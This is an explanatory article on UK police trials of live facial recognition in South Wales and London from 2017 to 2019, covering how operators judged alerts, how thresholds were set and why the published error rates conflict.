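# Field Observation of UK Police Officers Responding to Live Facial Recognition Alerts

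## How a live facial recognition deployment works

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces in real time. Police forces in Britain use it to look for people in busy places, such as outside stadiums, on shopping streets and near stations. When the software finds a close enough resemblance, it shows the two pictures on a screen, and officers decide whether to stop the person. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) ran the first long public trials, and researchers from Cardiff University and the University of Essex observed the officers at work between 2017 and 2019.

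Testing the software alone can measure how often it pairs the right faces, but not whether an officer will believe a wrong pairing or whether a radio message will reach a colleague before the person is out of sight. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police’s Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, argued that earlier evaluations tended to use controlled settings or measure only narrow features of the technology. They wanted to know whether and how it helped police work. They came to prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition, because operators, not the algorithm, decided whether two faces matched. In London, the Met ran its own evaluation, mostly of technical performance. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, covered the planning, the legal basis, and what happened in the control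 room and on the street. The Davies and Fussey teams worked separately and compared results only after collecting most of their data. Fussey, Davies and Innes combined the findings in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2020).

### From the camera to the street

Suppose a woman walks along a shopping street towards a police van with two cameras on its roof. The system will compare her face, and every other passing face, with a watchlist of facial images that police staff loaded before the deployment. Most of the South Wales watchlists held about 400 to 1,300 images, and those the Essex team saw in London held 306 to 2,401.

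The cameras cover a patch of pavement known as the zone of recognition. When the woman enters it, the software detects her face, measures the distances between its features and turns them into a numerical signature, which it compares with those of the watchlist images. In South Wales, the system could in theory analyse 300 faces a second on its first settings, ten in each of 30 video frames. The force later cut that to 50 because the laptops could not keep up. If no image resembles her closely enough, there is no alert, and the Met's stated practice was to discard her signature at once.

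If an image resembles her, the software issues an alert, which suggests a match but does not confirm her identity. Alerts should appear almost immediately, but at the first big South Wales deployment the Cardiff researchers repeatedly saw them lag by a second or two, and once by 90 seconds. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 100 metres in 90 seconds, and one operator called the tool "operationally useless".

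The alert goes to an operator, an officer or civilian staff member in the van or a nearby control room. Most vans had two operators. They see the live image beside the watchlist image and decide whether the alert is credible enough to act on, a step called adjudication. Operators in South Wales told Davies and colleagues that they compared eyes, nose, mouth, jawline and hairline. The Met's standard was the balance of probability, so the match had to seem more likely right than wrong.

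How long operators have to assess an alert depends on where the officers on the street are standing. At Stratford, in east London, the Met placed officers directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so anyone who set off an alert passed them within a few seconds. Placing officers further away gives operators more time to think but makes it more likely that the officers will lose the person. Equipment failures could leave operators with even less time. In Leicester Square, an operator whose radio and tablet had both stopped working made a decision that Fussey and colleagues described as "near instant", then jumped out of the van and ran after a man who was not the person on the watchlist.

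If the operators think an alert is credible, they radio a description to the intervention team, the officers on the street who find and stop the person. Describing the person can be difficult because the cameras zoom in tightly on faces, so the operators may not know what the person is wearing below the neck. In Cardiff, the software once flagged a cyclist whose bicycle was out of the frame, and the intervention team could not understand how the suspect had disappeared so quickly. Some London officers also carried handheld devices that showed them the alert directly.

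When officers found the person, the Met's script had them offer a leaflet, explain that an alert had come up, and ask for the person's name to verify their identity and the accuracy of the alert. Most people produced an identity document. If they did not, officers used a mobile fingerprint scanner. The stop can come minutes after the alert. At Romford, in outer London, Fussey and Murray logged one alert at 14:30 and the resulting stop at 14:40. After the identity check, officers arrest the person, take some lesser step or let them go. A correct alert can still end with no action, because a watchlist may include someone whose case the courts have already dealt with.

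The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice of 2013 required human intervention before any decision based on the software affected someone, and section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 barred significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised them. An alert alone gave officers no new power over the person it flagged. An officer may ask anyone a question in the street, but the person generally does not have to answer or stay unless the officer has a further legal ground, such as reasonable suspicion of an offence.

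### The similarity score and the threshold

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the woman sets off an alert only if her score reaches a threshold set by the police. NEC, the company that supplied both forces, recommended 0.55. The Met used that threshold in all the deployments the Essex team observed. South Wales Police started at 0.55, raised it to 0.60 for a music festival, got very few alerts, lowered it to 0.57 and then settled on 0.59. The score measures how alike two images are, and strangers can look alike, so a score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

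Two consecutive days of deployment in Soho, central London, show how the threshold affects alerts. The Met used a watchlist of 2,226 images and a threshold of 0.55 on both days. On 17 December 2018 the system issued five alerts, with scores from 0.55 to 0.58. An identity check confirmed one of them, which had scored 0.56. On 18 December the system issued nine alerts, with scores from 0.55 to 0.63, and the only one confirmed by an identity check was the one that scored 0.63. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would have issued only that correct alert on the second day, but it would have issued none on the first day and missed a person on the watchlist.

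That missed person would also have gone uncounted, because operators in the van don't learn of anyone on the watchlist who passes without an alert. Watching the operators therefore cannot show how many people the software misses. South Wales Police partly got round this by adding its own officers' faces to a separate watchlist, since it could know when they had walked past a camera.

Thresholds have risen since the trials, and watchlists have grown far more. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a public log, lists a threshold of 0.64 and watchlists mostly of about 17,000 to 18,700 images. The rise from 0.55 to 0.64 is hard to interpret because a new version of the algorithm can score the same pair of faces differently. A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

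### Why most alerts can be wrong

If 10,000 people pass the cameras in a day and five of them are on the watchlist, a system that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unlisted people will produce about ten false alerts. If it also catches all five listed people, the operators will see about 15 alerts, two-thirds of them wrong. With only one listed person in the crowd, about ten of 11 alerts would be wrong, although the system's error rates would be the same.

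The rate of one in 1,000 comes from Johanna Morley, the Met's senior technologist, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. DIGIT also reported a police claim that the cameras could identify 70% of suspects. At those rates, the imaginary crowd would produce ten false alerts and three or four correct ones. DIGIT contrasted the police figures with an independent report's finding that the technology was "81% inaccurate". Morley's rate and the 81% can both be correct, because hers is the share of all scanned faces that trigger a false alert, while the 81% is the share of alerts that are false.

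Better software greatly changes these figures. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later tested the algorithm the Met was using. At a threshold of 0.6 it found 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. The same crowd of 10,000 would then produce four or five correct alerts and about two false ones. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* put the false alert rate at about one in 6,000 faces and tied it to the size of the Met's watchlist, so it would not hold for every list. In October 2025 the Met reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. At that rate a crowd of 10,000 would produce a false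 alert roughly one day in 30. The two-thirds in the example therefore applies to the period of the trials, not to today.

The false alert rate depends heavily on the denominator. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded nine alerts, one of them false, from an estimated 7,720 faces. The Met's log gives the false alert rate as 0.01%, which is the share of all faces scanned. An operator deciding whether to believe an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, which was 11%.

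### Credible, stopped, proved right

Another weakness of the 81% figure is that it counts every alert as a failure unless someone confirmed the match. In 20 of the 34 cases counted as failures, nobody checked, because operators had rejected the alert or officers had lost the person in the crowd. The system may be reported as having "worked" when an operator thinks an alert is credible, when officers stop the person, or when an identity check proves that the person is the one on the watchlist. Each of these definitions produces a different count.

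On 18 December in Soho, officers judged three of the nine alerts credible. They lost two of those people in the crowd and stopped the third, who was the person on the watchlist. The day before, they had stopped three people, only one of whom was a correct match. Nobody knows whether the two people lost in the crowd, or those whose alerts operators dismissed, were on the watchlist, so Fussey and colleagues described such alerts as "not verifiably correct" rather than wrong.

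In the South Wales trial, a "true positive" was an alert that an operator had judged correct, whether or not anyone then checked the person's identity. At the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, operators marked 22 alerts as true. Officers stopped five of those people, confirmed the match and arrested them. They stopped seven others and found that the operator had been wrong. For the rest, the logbooks recorded no clear outcome. A South Wales "true positive" is therefore closer to what the London researchers called a credible match, and the two forces' percentages can't be compared directly because the South Wales figure is based on operators' judgments rather than identity checks.

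The same problem has come up outside the trials. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that sent observers to London deployments, reported that some people had set off an alert and walked on without being stopped, and that the Met had sometimes recorded those alerts as true. The Met's 2026 log has separate columns for confirmed alerts, unconfirmed alerts, arrests and cases where officers took no action. This is an improvement, although an alert logged as "true" but "unconfirmed" still depends on someone's judgement that two pictures show the same person.

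### The two trials

South Wales Police began training operators in May 2017 and first used the system on a large scale that month, in the week of the Champions League football final in Cardiff. The Cardiff team followed the trial until March 2018 and observed seven deployments for a total of 35 hours. The Met had started in August 2016, but the Essex team observed only the last six of its ten deployments, beginning in June 2018. The team spent more than 50 hours at those six and also attended briefings and debriefings.

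| Date | Force | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | Met | Notting Hill Carnival |
| May–June 2017 | South Wales | Champions League final week, Cardiff |
| August 2017 | Met | Notting Hill Carnival |
| September–October 2017 | South Wales | Elvis festival in Porthcawl; police operation and boxing match in Cardiff |
| November 2017 | Met | Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall |
| November–December 2017 | South Wales | Rugby internationals, concerts and searches for wanted people |
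| January–March 2018 | South Wales | Royal visit, Six Nations rugby and a concert |
| June 2018 | Met | Port of Hull, with Humberside Police |
| June and July 2018 | Met | Stratford, two deployments (Essex team present) |
| December 2018 | Met | Soho, two deployments (Essex team present) |
| January and February 2019 | Met | Romford, two deployments (Essex team present) |

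## What the Cardiff researchers saw in South Wales, 2017 to 2018

South Wales Police applied to the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, for £1.95 million to buy and test facial recognition, and committed £600,000 of its own money over two years. The Home Office required an independent evaluation as a condition of the grant, and Cardiff University's police research institute took it on. The money for the research came through the force, according to Fussey and colleagues, and so did much of the data. This doesn't seem to have made the researchers less critical, since their report repeatedly describes frozen screens, absent officers and blank log entries. But they depended on the force for access, and it never gave them its precise criteria for putting someone on a watchlist.

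After the first deployment, the team delivered an interim report, and NEC then offered the force a new algorithm. Differences between the early and late deployments therefore partly reflect the evaluators' influence on the trial.

Six researchers observed for 20 and a half hours during the week of the Champions League final, moving between vans and fixed cameras around Cardiff. One researcher covered four later deployments alone, for 17 hours. These figures, from the appendix to Davies and colleagues, total about 37 hours at five events, which doesn't quite match the 35 hours at seven deployments in the joint paper. The force often ran two or three vans at once, so a lone observer missed whatever happened in the others.

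For the rest, the researchers relied on records. The software saved every alert and its score. Operators had to write down each alert, their decision and any action in logbooks, which were the only record of how they had judged the alerts. Most of the study's numbers therefore depend on notes that operators wrote by hand while busy in a van. The team also sent a questionnaire to the Champions League operators and received 31 replies, a response rate of 82%.

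### Three hours with an engineer

The force trained 38 operators, both police officers and civilian staff, in small groups in May 2017. Two researchers sat in on one session, run by an NEC software engineer who had expected five trainees and got about nine. It lasted around three hours, and the researchers called it "quite basic". After a slideshow, the trainees sat in pairs at laptops, created a watchlist, added their own photographs and saw what an alert looked like. On 30 May, the day before the first deployment, police officers led a longer briefing on how the stops would work and handed out a 14-page booklet. In describing these sessions, the researchers mention no instruction in comparing unfamiliar faces, although that was the operators' main job.

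There was no formal training after that. Newcomers got brief instructions from someone who had used the system before, so by the end of the study many operators had never attended a session.

Only 23% of the operators who answered the questionnaire had any experience of CCTV or surveillance, and that experience could mislead those who had it. CCTV operators usually keep the picture wide to follow someone's behaviour, whereas facial recognition needs a close view of the face. One officer who was used to CCTV zoomed the cameras out to show more of the street, which overloaded the laptop, and the system stopped detecting faces.

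All of the operators said they would feel confident or very confident using the system again, and 84% said they would volunteer again. Yet during the same week, the researchers had watched operators grow bored and frustrated with a stream of wrong alerts. The questionnaire measured how comfortable operators felt with the equipment and did not test how well they could tell faces apart. Nearly a quarter disagreed that the training had covered everything they needed. The one person who would not volunteer again wrote that the software training had not been "tailored to what we were actually doing when we were deployed".

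### An alert in the van

Alerts normally came with a noise that drew the operators' attention to the screen. They looked at the two images, sometimes double-clicked to open a wider view of the scene, made up their minds and looked outside for the person. Sometimes one operator described the face aloud from the still image while the other searched the crowd. At every deployment the researchers observed, operators knew they had to decide quickly or lose the person.

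The screen also showed background information about the person on the watchlist, such as the type of offence, and operators told the researchers that this helped them decide. Knowing that a man is wanted for burglary may make a stop seem more worthwhile, but it's hard to see how it could help an operator judge whether the passer-by is that man.

Operators could also see the similarity score. Their trainers had told them to ignore it and judge the images, but Fussey and colleagues reported that operators often read scores aloud, particularly high ones. At the rugby matches of late 2017 and early 2018, operators accepted more alerts as the scores rose. The scores may have influenced them, or the higher-scoring pairs may have looked more alike. The Cardiff data can't separate these explanations because the operators saw the scores and the faces together.

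In some vans, one person made most of the decisions and the others contributed little, so having two operators did not guarantee a second opinion. When officers and civilian staff worked together, the officer's view often prevailed, although the study contains no evidence that officers were better at comparing faces.

Operators' trust in the system varied with the alerts they got. One operator grew frustrated because his van was producing few correct alerts, and he began to distrust the alerts he got. On the same day, colleagues elsewhere in the city centre used the system to find and arrest several people. The researchers also worried that long shifts looking at faces in a cramped van might leave operators tired or "face blind", though they did not test this.

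### Where the sequence broke

The 90-second delay at the Champions League was one of several technical failures that week. One laptop froze with a dialogue box that nobody could close, while further alerts queued behind it. Other alerts arrived without the sound. The force had bought the system partly to search crowds at big events, but dense crowds caused much of the trouble because every face in the picture added to the laptop's work. In February 2018, the system stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes because of the crowd heading down Queen Street after the Wales v Scotland rugby match. The laptop had four processors, but the software could not spread the work across them.

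Light was another problem. Bright sun washed out faces or made people squint. Even the new algorithm stopped working after dark, and many of the deployments took place on winter evenings.

Even when the software worked and the operators were sure of a match, they did not always have officers to send. Intervention teams left their posts to help with other jobs. Some locations had no team, and at others the operators did not know where the team was. In miserable weather, officers sometimes sat in the van. At Anthony Joshua's boxing match in October 2017, one operator wanted officers to stop a woman and check her identity, but no team was available. At the same event, two vans received possible matches at nearly the same time, and the intervention teams could not deal with both.

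The available teams had to work from a spoken description, which often left out clothing because the camera was zoomed in tightly. On a rugby day, even knowing the clothing might have been little use because thousands of people were wearing red jerseys.

NEC was supposed to solve this with a mobile app that would send each alert straight to officers' phones. The phones had to be on the same secure police Wi-Fi network as the laptop, and the network's security seemed to conflict with the app. Phones dropped off the network without the operators or the intervention teams noticing, and some alerts arrived late. The app was ineffective at every event, so the force began looking into developing its own.

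Operators did not always learn the outcome of a stop, although the researchers thought knowing it would have helped them. Operators who never find out when they have sent colleagues after the wrong person have little chance of getting better at judging faces.

The sequence did sometimes work as planned. At the boxing match, uniformed officers were waiting in one of the vans when its operators accepted an alert. They got out, stopped the person, confirmed the identification and made an arrest.

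### What the event figures show

Fussey and colleagues published the number of alerts at each event and the number that operators judged credible. Davies and colleagues gave the thresholds for the larger events.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Champions League final week, 2017 | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
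| Search for wanted people, Cardiff, October | Old | Not given | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Autumn rugby, four matches | New | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Kasabian concert | New | Not given | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Liam Gallagher concert | New | Not given | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Search for wanted people, Cardiff, December | New | Not given | 10 | 8 (80%) |
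| Search for wanted people, Swansea, December | New | Not given | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Royal visit, 2018 | New | Not given | 0 | – |
| Six Nations rugby, three matches | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Stereophonics concert | New | Not given | 5 | 0 (0%) |

In *How facial recognition technology aids police*, Davies, Dawson and Innes (2018) highlighted a rise in the share of alerts judged correct, from 3% at the Champions League to 46% at the Six Nations. They credited officers' growing experience and the better algorithm. Both probably helped, but the share did not rise steadily between those events. Operators accepted 61% of alerts at the Elvis festival with the old algorithm, but with the new one they accepted 14% at the autumn rugby matches and none at the Stereophonics concert. Many of the events produced so few alerts that one or two decisions would change the percentage considerably.

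Several things changed at once, including the threshold. More than 1,600 of the 2,632 Champions League alerts scored 0.57 or lower, so a threshold of 0.58 would have removed over 60% of the alerts, including any correct matches at those scores. Later settings were not always consistent. At the Italy match in March 2018, one van still seems to have been running at 0.55 because its laptop had kept the old settings.

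The watchlist images changed too. For the Champions League, the force had gathered pictures from British, Spanish, Italian and other European police, including some from surveillance or social media. People in them were smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Fifteen people on the watchlists accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of them had pictures taken outside a custody suite. The force then restricted its watchlists to good custody photographs and started a programme to improve how staff took new ones. This reduced the problem but did not end it. One woman's watchlist image produced ten false alerts across the autumn and Six Nations matches, although the researchers could see nothing particularly wrong with it.

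The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from the boxing match, where the force ran it on one laptop alongside the old version, using the same live camera feeds. The new algorithm repeatedly issued alerts that the old one missed. As daylight faded, it still detected most of the faces in view when the old one detected none. But the force moved the laptop around during the day, so the researchers could not compare the two systematically.

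Crowd size also matters. More than 310,000 people were in Cardiff on the day of the Champions League final, far more than at a seaside Elvis festival. The force did not count the faces scanned at the early events, so nobody can calculate how many false alerts there were per face scanned. It began counting in one van at some of the autumn rugby matches. In May 2018 it reported ten false matches from more than 44,000 face scans at a music festival in Swansea, according to Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag*.

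### The gaps in the logbooks

Operators often failed to record what they had decided. Across the events for which the Cardiff team had complete data, about a quarter of alerts had no clear decision (654 of 2,710 at the early events and 36 of 146 at the later ones). At the autumn rugby matches, operators left 20 of the 91 alerts out of the logbooks, entered no result for seven and made unclear entries for three. They accepted 13 alerts, which was 14% of the total but 21% of the 61 with a clear decision.

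These gaps don't show in the report's summary, which lists 2,900 alerts, with 144 confirmed by operators and 2,755 "categorised as 'false positives'". But at the events with complete data, operators recorded only 2,034 rejections. Most of the other 700 or so "false positives" must be alerts for which nobody wrote down a clear decision. The number of accepted alerts is also uncertain, because the figures for the events in the table above add up to 158, not 144.

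The separate watchlist of police officers' faces had the same problem. At the Champions League, operators recorded no decision for 157 of its 367 alerts. The researchers left this list out of their later event counts and ran a small trial with volunteers instead.

The force's own figures for the Champions League are different again. BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* reported 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. The force counted the other 173 as correct, more than twice the Cardiff total of 78. Peskett (2025), in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales*, reported police data showing 2,632 alerts, 173 positive and 2,554 incorrect. These figures can't all be right, because the positive and incorrect alerts add up to 2,727. Subtracting Cardiff's 78 from 2,632 gives 2,554, so someone may have mixed the two counts.

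The same police data record 101 interventions and one arrest during the Champions League deployment. But the force did not want to arrest everyone on its lists. One list held people who posed no immediate threat, and the police only wanted to know if they were present.

### What happened to the 22 accepted alerts

For the Six Nations matches, the force introduced logbooks designed for facial recognition, with a column for what happened after the operator's decision. Operators accepted 22 of the 48 alerts and rejected 22, and data for the other four were missing. The accepted alerts were made up of the five arrests, the seven mistaken stops and ten unresolved cases.

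These outcomes allow a rough check of the operators' judgement. Officers established whether the operators' match was correct in 12 cases, and it was correct in five of them (42%). Including the ten unresolved alerts, the operators were right in at least five of 22 cases (23%), if all ten were wrong, and at most 15 (68%), if all ten were correct.

The headline figure of 46% measures how often operators agreed with the software. It counts all 22 accepted alerts as "true positives", including the seven that officers had already found to be wrong. Officers had confirmed only five of the 48 alerts, or 10%, though some of the others may well have been correct.

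The report's figures for these outcomes contain a few mistakes. It lists eight unclear outcomes and one missing outcome, which bring the total to 21 instead of 22. The eight should probably be nine, because the report gives it as 41%, which is nine of 22. One table gives two arrests for the Six Nations, while the text gives five. The report's total of 14 arrests with the new algorithm only works if five is correct. That total includes four arrests from the December searches in Cardiff and Swansea, but the 146 alerts used to calculate the 10% arrest rate don't include alerts from those searches. Without those four arrests, the rate is about 7%.

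The logbooks are probably missing some stops as well. South Wales Police's *Freedom of Information Request 584/18* (2018) lists seven interventions for the match on 11 March and six for the one on 17 March. That makes 13 at two matches, but the logbooks clearly record only 12 stops across all three. If the force counted the same thing as the researchers, at least one of the unclear alerts led to a stop.

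In the same reply, the force said that nobody had been arrested after a false alert and credited the importance it placed on "human judgement". Operators did reject most alerts, but in the seven wrong stops at the Six Nations, the operator had judged wrongly and the officers on the street discovered the mistake.

### "Assisted" recognition and its reception

Davies and colleagues contrasted the "assisted" recognition in the vans with passport gates, where the algorithm works with little human input. The Champions League results support that description, because operators there rejected the great majority of the suggestions on which they recorded a decision. The operators made the decisions, but the Six Nations results show that they could often be wrong.

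The researchers concluded that the technology helped police find some people they would probably have missed. After a violent offence at a nightclub in late 2017, staff compared CCTV images with the force's custody photographs and identified a suspect. When he walked down Queen Street in February 2018, the live cameras picked him out, and officers arrested him. But such results took more effort and money than the force had probably expected. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that the system had raised detections, reduced repeat offending or improved community cohesion, all of which were promised in the funding bid.

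The university's publicity was more favourable. Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018) stated that the live system could correctly identify "a person of interest around 76% of the time". The figure came from the small volunteer trial during the Italy match. Seven volunteers had their photographs added to the watchlist and walked past the cameras more than 90 times in total, at different speeds and sometimes in hats, scarves or glasses. The system recognised them on 76% of these walks. One volunteer was blinking and trying not to laugh in his photograph, and the system missed him half the time.

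The trial measured how often the cameras recognised people on the list, which could not be calculated from the logbooks. It did not measure how many alerts were correct, so the 76% and 46% figures measure different things. The researchers warned that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about accuracy. They had not tested the cameras in low light or checked for differences between ethnic groups.

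Richard Lewis, the force's deputy chief constable, welcomed the report's "balanced perspective" and hoped it would correct misinformation in the press. In BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*, home affairs correspondent Danny Shaw called the report "arguably the most significant study yet" of police facial recognition. Shaw concluded that a match should direct officers towards someone but not count as proof of that person's identity. The researchers had found the force using alerts this way.

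The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Facial recognition software, more accurate, but fair?* welcomed the evaluation but doubted that the trial had been worth the money. It put the cost at close to £2 million and noted that the cameras had led to few arrests. The researchers counted 18 from the live system. A later deployment did somewhat better, with three arrests from 12 alerts when the data protection regulator, the ICO (2019), observed the force in Cardiff city centre on 23 February 2019.

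Peskett reported that, by August 2025, facial recognition had cost South Wales Police more than £3.5 million and led to 93 arrests. Dividing the spending by the arrests would exaggerate the cost of each arrest, because the spending appears to cover every use of facial recognition, while the arrests can only be those from live cameras. The force had already credited its searches of still images with more than 450 arrests by August 2018.

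## The 42 alerts studied in London, 2018 to 2019

The Met invited Fussey and Murray to study its trial and gave them access, but the Economic and Social Research Council, a public body that funds academic research, paid for the work through a human rights project at the University of Essex. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrongly wrote that the force had commissioned the report. The University of Essex, in *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), called it the first independently funded academic report on a British force's use of the technology. The evaluators in South Wales had received their funding through the force there.

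Fussey, a criminologist, led the observations, and Murray, a human rights lawyer, led the legal analysis. They joined after the Met's fourth deployment, so they could not examine in detail why the force had decided to run a trial. The research team then observed each deployment from beginning to end, for more than 50 hours in all. They spent most of that time in the control room, where officers watched the screens and argued over alerts. They also followed the intervention teams, plain-clothes officers and the uniformed officers who explained the cameras to the public. They attended the briefing before each deployment and the debriefing, usually the next day. Weeks or months often separated the deployments, so the researchers could go back to officers with questions.

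They also interviewed people outside the force, including some from Liberty and Big Brother Watch, two civil liberties groups whose staff had watched many of the stops from the street. The Met did not refuse any request to speak to its staff.

The Met used one location at a time, so a researcher could be present for every alert. This was impossible in Cardiff when three vans were working at once. The researchers logged the outcomes by hand and checked them with the Met's technical evaluation team. The two teams settled differences of fact in advance and used the same statistics, so their later dispute was about how to interpret them.

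### From 46 alerts to eight confirmed matches

The system issued 46 alerts at the six deployments. Fussey and Murray excluded three because the intervention teams were not yet in place to act on them. They excluded a fourth as a repeat. It occurred at Romford on 31 January, when someone whom officers had already stopped and identified walked past the cameras again about an hour later.

Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 alerts and judged 26 credible. They went after all 26 people, lost four and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

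| Deployment | Watchlist | Alerts | Rejected | Credible | Lost | Stopped | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
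| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | – | 42 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 14 |

The researchers counted an alert as credible if any officer tried to intercept the person, whatever the operators decided. The 26 credible alerts therefore include some that the control room had rejected, but where street officers saw the alert on a handheld device and stopped the person. The number is a good record of how often police acted, but it overstates how often the operators accepted the software's match.

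They also followed the Met in counting people rather than on-screen notices. If the software matched one passer-by to two watchlist records at about the same moment, they counted it as one alert.

The table in the joint paper by Fussey and colleagues adds up to 43 alerts, 27 of them credible and nine correct. Each total includes one extra alert, the repeat at Romford, which the Met's evaluators had also kept in their statistics. It could reasonably be included in a test of the software, which recognised the right person twice. But officers did not stop that person again, so including it in a study of police decisions counts the same case twice. Including it raises the share of alerts confirmed as correct only from 19% to 21%.

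The six deployments don't show a clear relationship between the length of the watchlist and the number of alerts, although some of the Met's planners justified much longer lists by arguing that they would produce more alerts. The same list of 2,226 images produced five alerts on one day in Soho and nine on the next. The first Stratford deployment was the shortest of the six but produced the most alerts for the size of its list. The second ran for ten hours and produced one alert. These totals can't isolate the effect of the list, because the number of alerts also depends on how many people pass the cameras and how long the cameras run.

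None of the five people stopped at Stratford was a correct match, compared with two of the four stopped in Soho and six of the 13 in Romford. The Met tightened its watchlist criteria after Stratford and brought in apparently better cameras after Soho, so a single error rate for all six deployments combines results from a changing system.

The 42 alerts also do not represent the whole trial. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, which the Essex team did not observe, produced 96 alerts from a list of 528 images. The Met was using an older algorithm then, and those alerts would have made up most of the sample if they had been included.

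### Why both 81% and 64% are right

Fussey and Murray wrote that eight of the 42 matches were "verifiably correct", and they warned in a footnote against reading this to mean that only eight were correct. The Guardian and Sky News broke the story in July 2019, and the figure of 81% spread. Verdict, a technology news site, made a broader claim than Fussey and Murray had, reporting that the software was "incorrect 81% of the time" and that four out of five suspects it flagged were not wanted by the police.

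The 81% figure covers the other 34 alerts, but identity checks showed only 14 of those to be wrong. The real share of wrong alerts could be as low as 33%, if all 20 unchecked matches were right, or as high as 81%, if they were all wrong.

The share of wrong alerts was probably near the top of that range. In three of the 16 rejected alerts, the two faces differed in gender or ethnicity, and Fussey and Murray thought it might be reasonable to assume that all 16 were false. On that assumption, between 71% and 81% of the alerts were wrong, depending on how many of the alerts for the four people lost were also wrong.

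Operators can reject a correct match. In Romford, street officers acted on an alert that the control room had rejected, and the identity check confirmed the match. Such a mistake would normally go unnoticed, because a person whose alert is rejected walks on without giving a name. The log can therefore be used to identify mistaken stops, but not mistaken rejections. To measure those, the police would have had to check the identity of people they had just decided not to suspect, or run the test with volunteers.

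The 64% is the share of stops that turned out to be wrong, 14 of 22, and the outcome of every stop is known. It is the better figure for how often the police stopped the wrong person after acting on an alert. However, it reflects both the software's accuracy and the officers' judgment, because officers chose which alerts to pursue. It is also imprecise because there were only 22 stops. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 43% to 80%.

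If the officers had correctly rejected all 14 wrong matches instead of stopping those people, the share of stops that were wrong would have fallen from 64% to zero. The 81% would not have changed, because 34 of the 42 alerts would still have lacked confirmation. The 81% is therefore a poor measure of whether human review protects people from wrongful stops. It is more useful for judging how many unconfirmed alerts the software gives officers to sort through.

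A third error rate comes from the Cardiff researchers' definition, under which an alert is false if the operator rejects it. Fussey and Murray applied this definition to London and got 38% (16 of 42). By the same definition, 62% of the London alerts were "true", compared with 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches in Cardiff. A force can raise this figure by accepting more alerts, so completed identity checks are a fairer basis for comparison. They confirmed eight of 22 matches in London (36%) and five of 12 at the Six Nations (42%), but these numbers are too small to show which force did better.

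The terms "true positive" and "false positive" were already causing confusion before the London study came out. Big Brother Watch had claimed that 98% of police matches nationally were false, apparently by comparing the number of alerts with the number of people whose identity officers had confirmed. Other evaluators thought the right comparison was with the number of faces scanned. Fussey and Murray did not try to settle the matter and mostly used the terms "verified correct" and "verified incorrect" instead.

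The 81% also depends on the threshold. The Essex team published similarity scores for the 37 eligible alerts in Soho and Romford. Nine scored 0.60 or higher. Identity checks confirmed six of these and disproved one, and officers rejected the other two. Of the 28 alerts below 0.60, checks confirmed only two. With a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.55, the Met would have had about a quarter as many alerts but missed two of its eight confirmed matches, both of which led to arrests.

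### The Met's response

Fussey and Murray concluded that no law explicitly authorised the Met's use of the technology and that it was "highly possible" a court would find the trials unlawful. They also thought a court might well find that the trials failed the human rights test of being "necessary in a democratic society".

The researchers had sent the Met a draft so that it could correct factual errors, but the force chose not to use its right of reply. After the report was published, Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, called its tone "negative and unbalanced". The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap* (2019) printed a longer version of his statement. In it, Ball said that the trial had a legal basis and had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders, and that the public would expect the police to try new methods. He did not dispute the alert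 count, which the Met's own evaluators had checked.

The Met preferred to calculate its error rate by dividing errors by the number of faces scanned. Thompson reported that this rate was 0.1% across the six trials. If the Met was counting the same 34 alerts as errors, the cameras must have scanned roughly 34,000 faces.

The rate per face is the right measure of a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert, and a police force can use it to estimate how many false alerts to expect from a crowd of a given size. It is also useful for comparing two algorithms on the same watchlist, because it does not depend on how many wanted people walk past.

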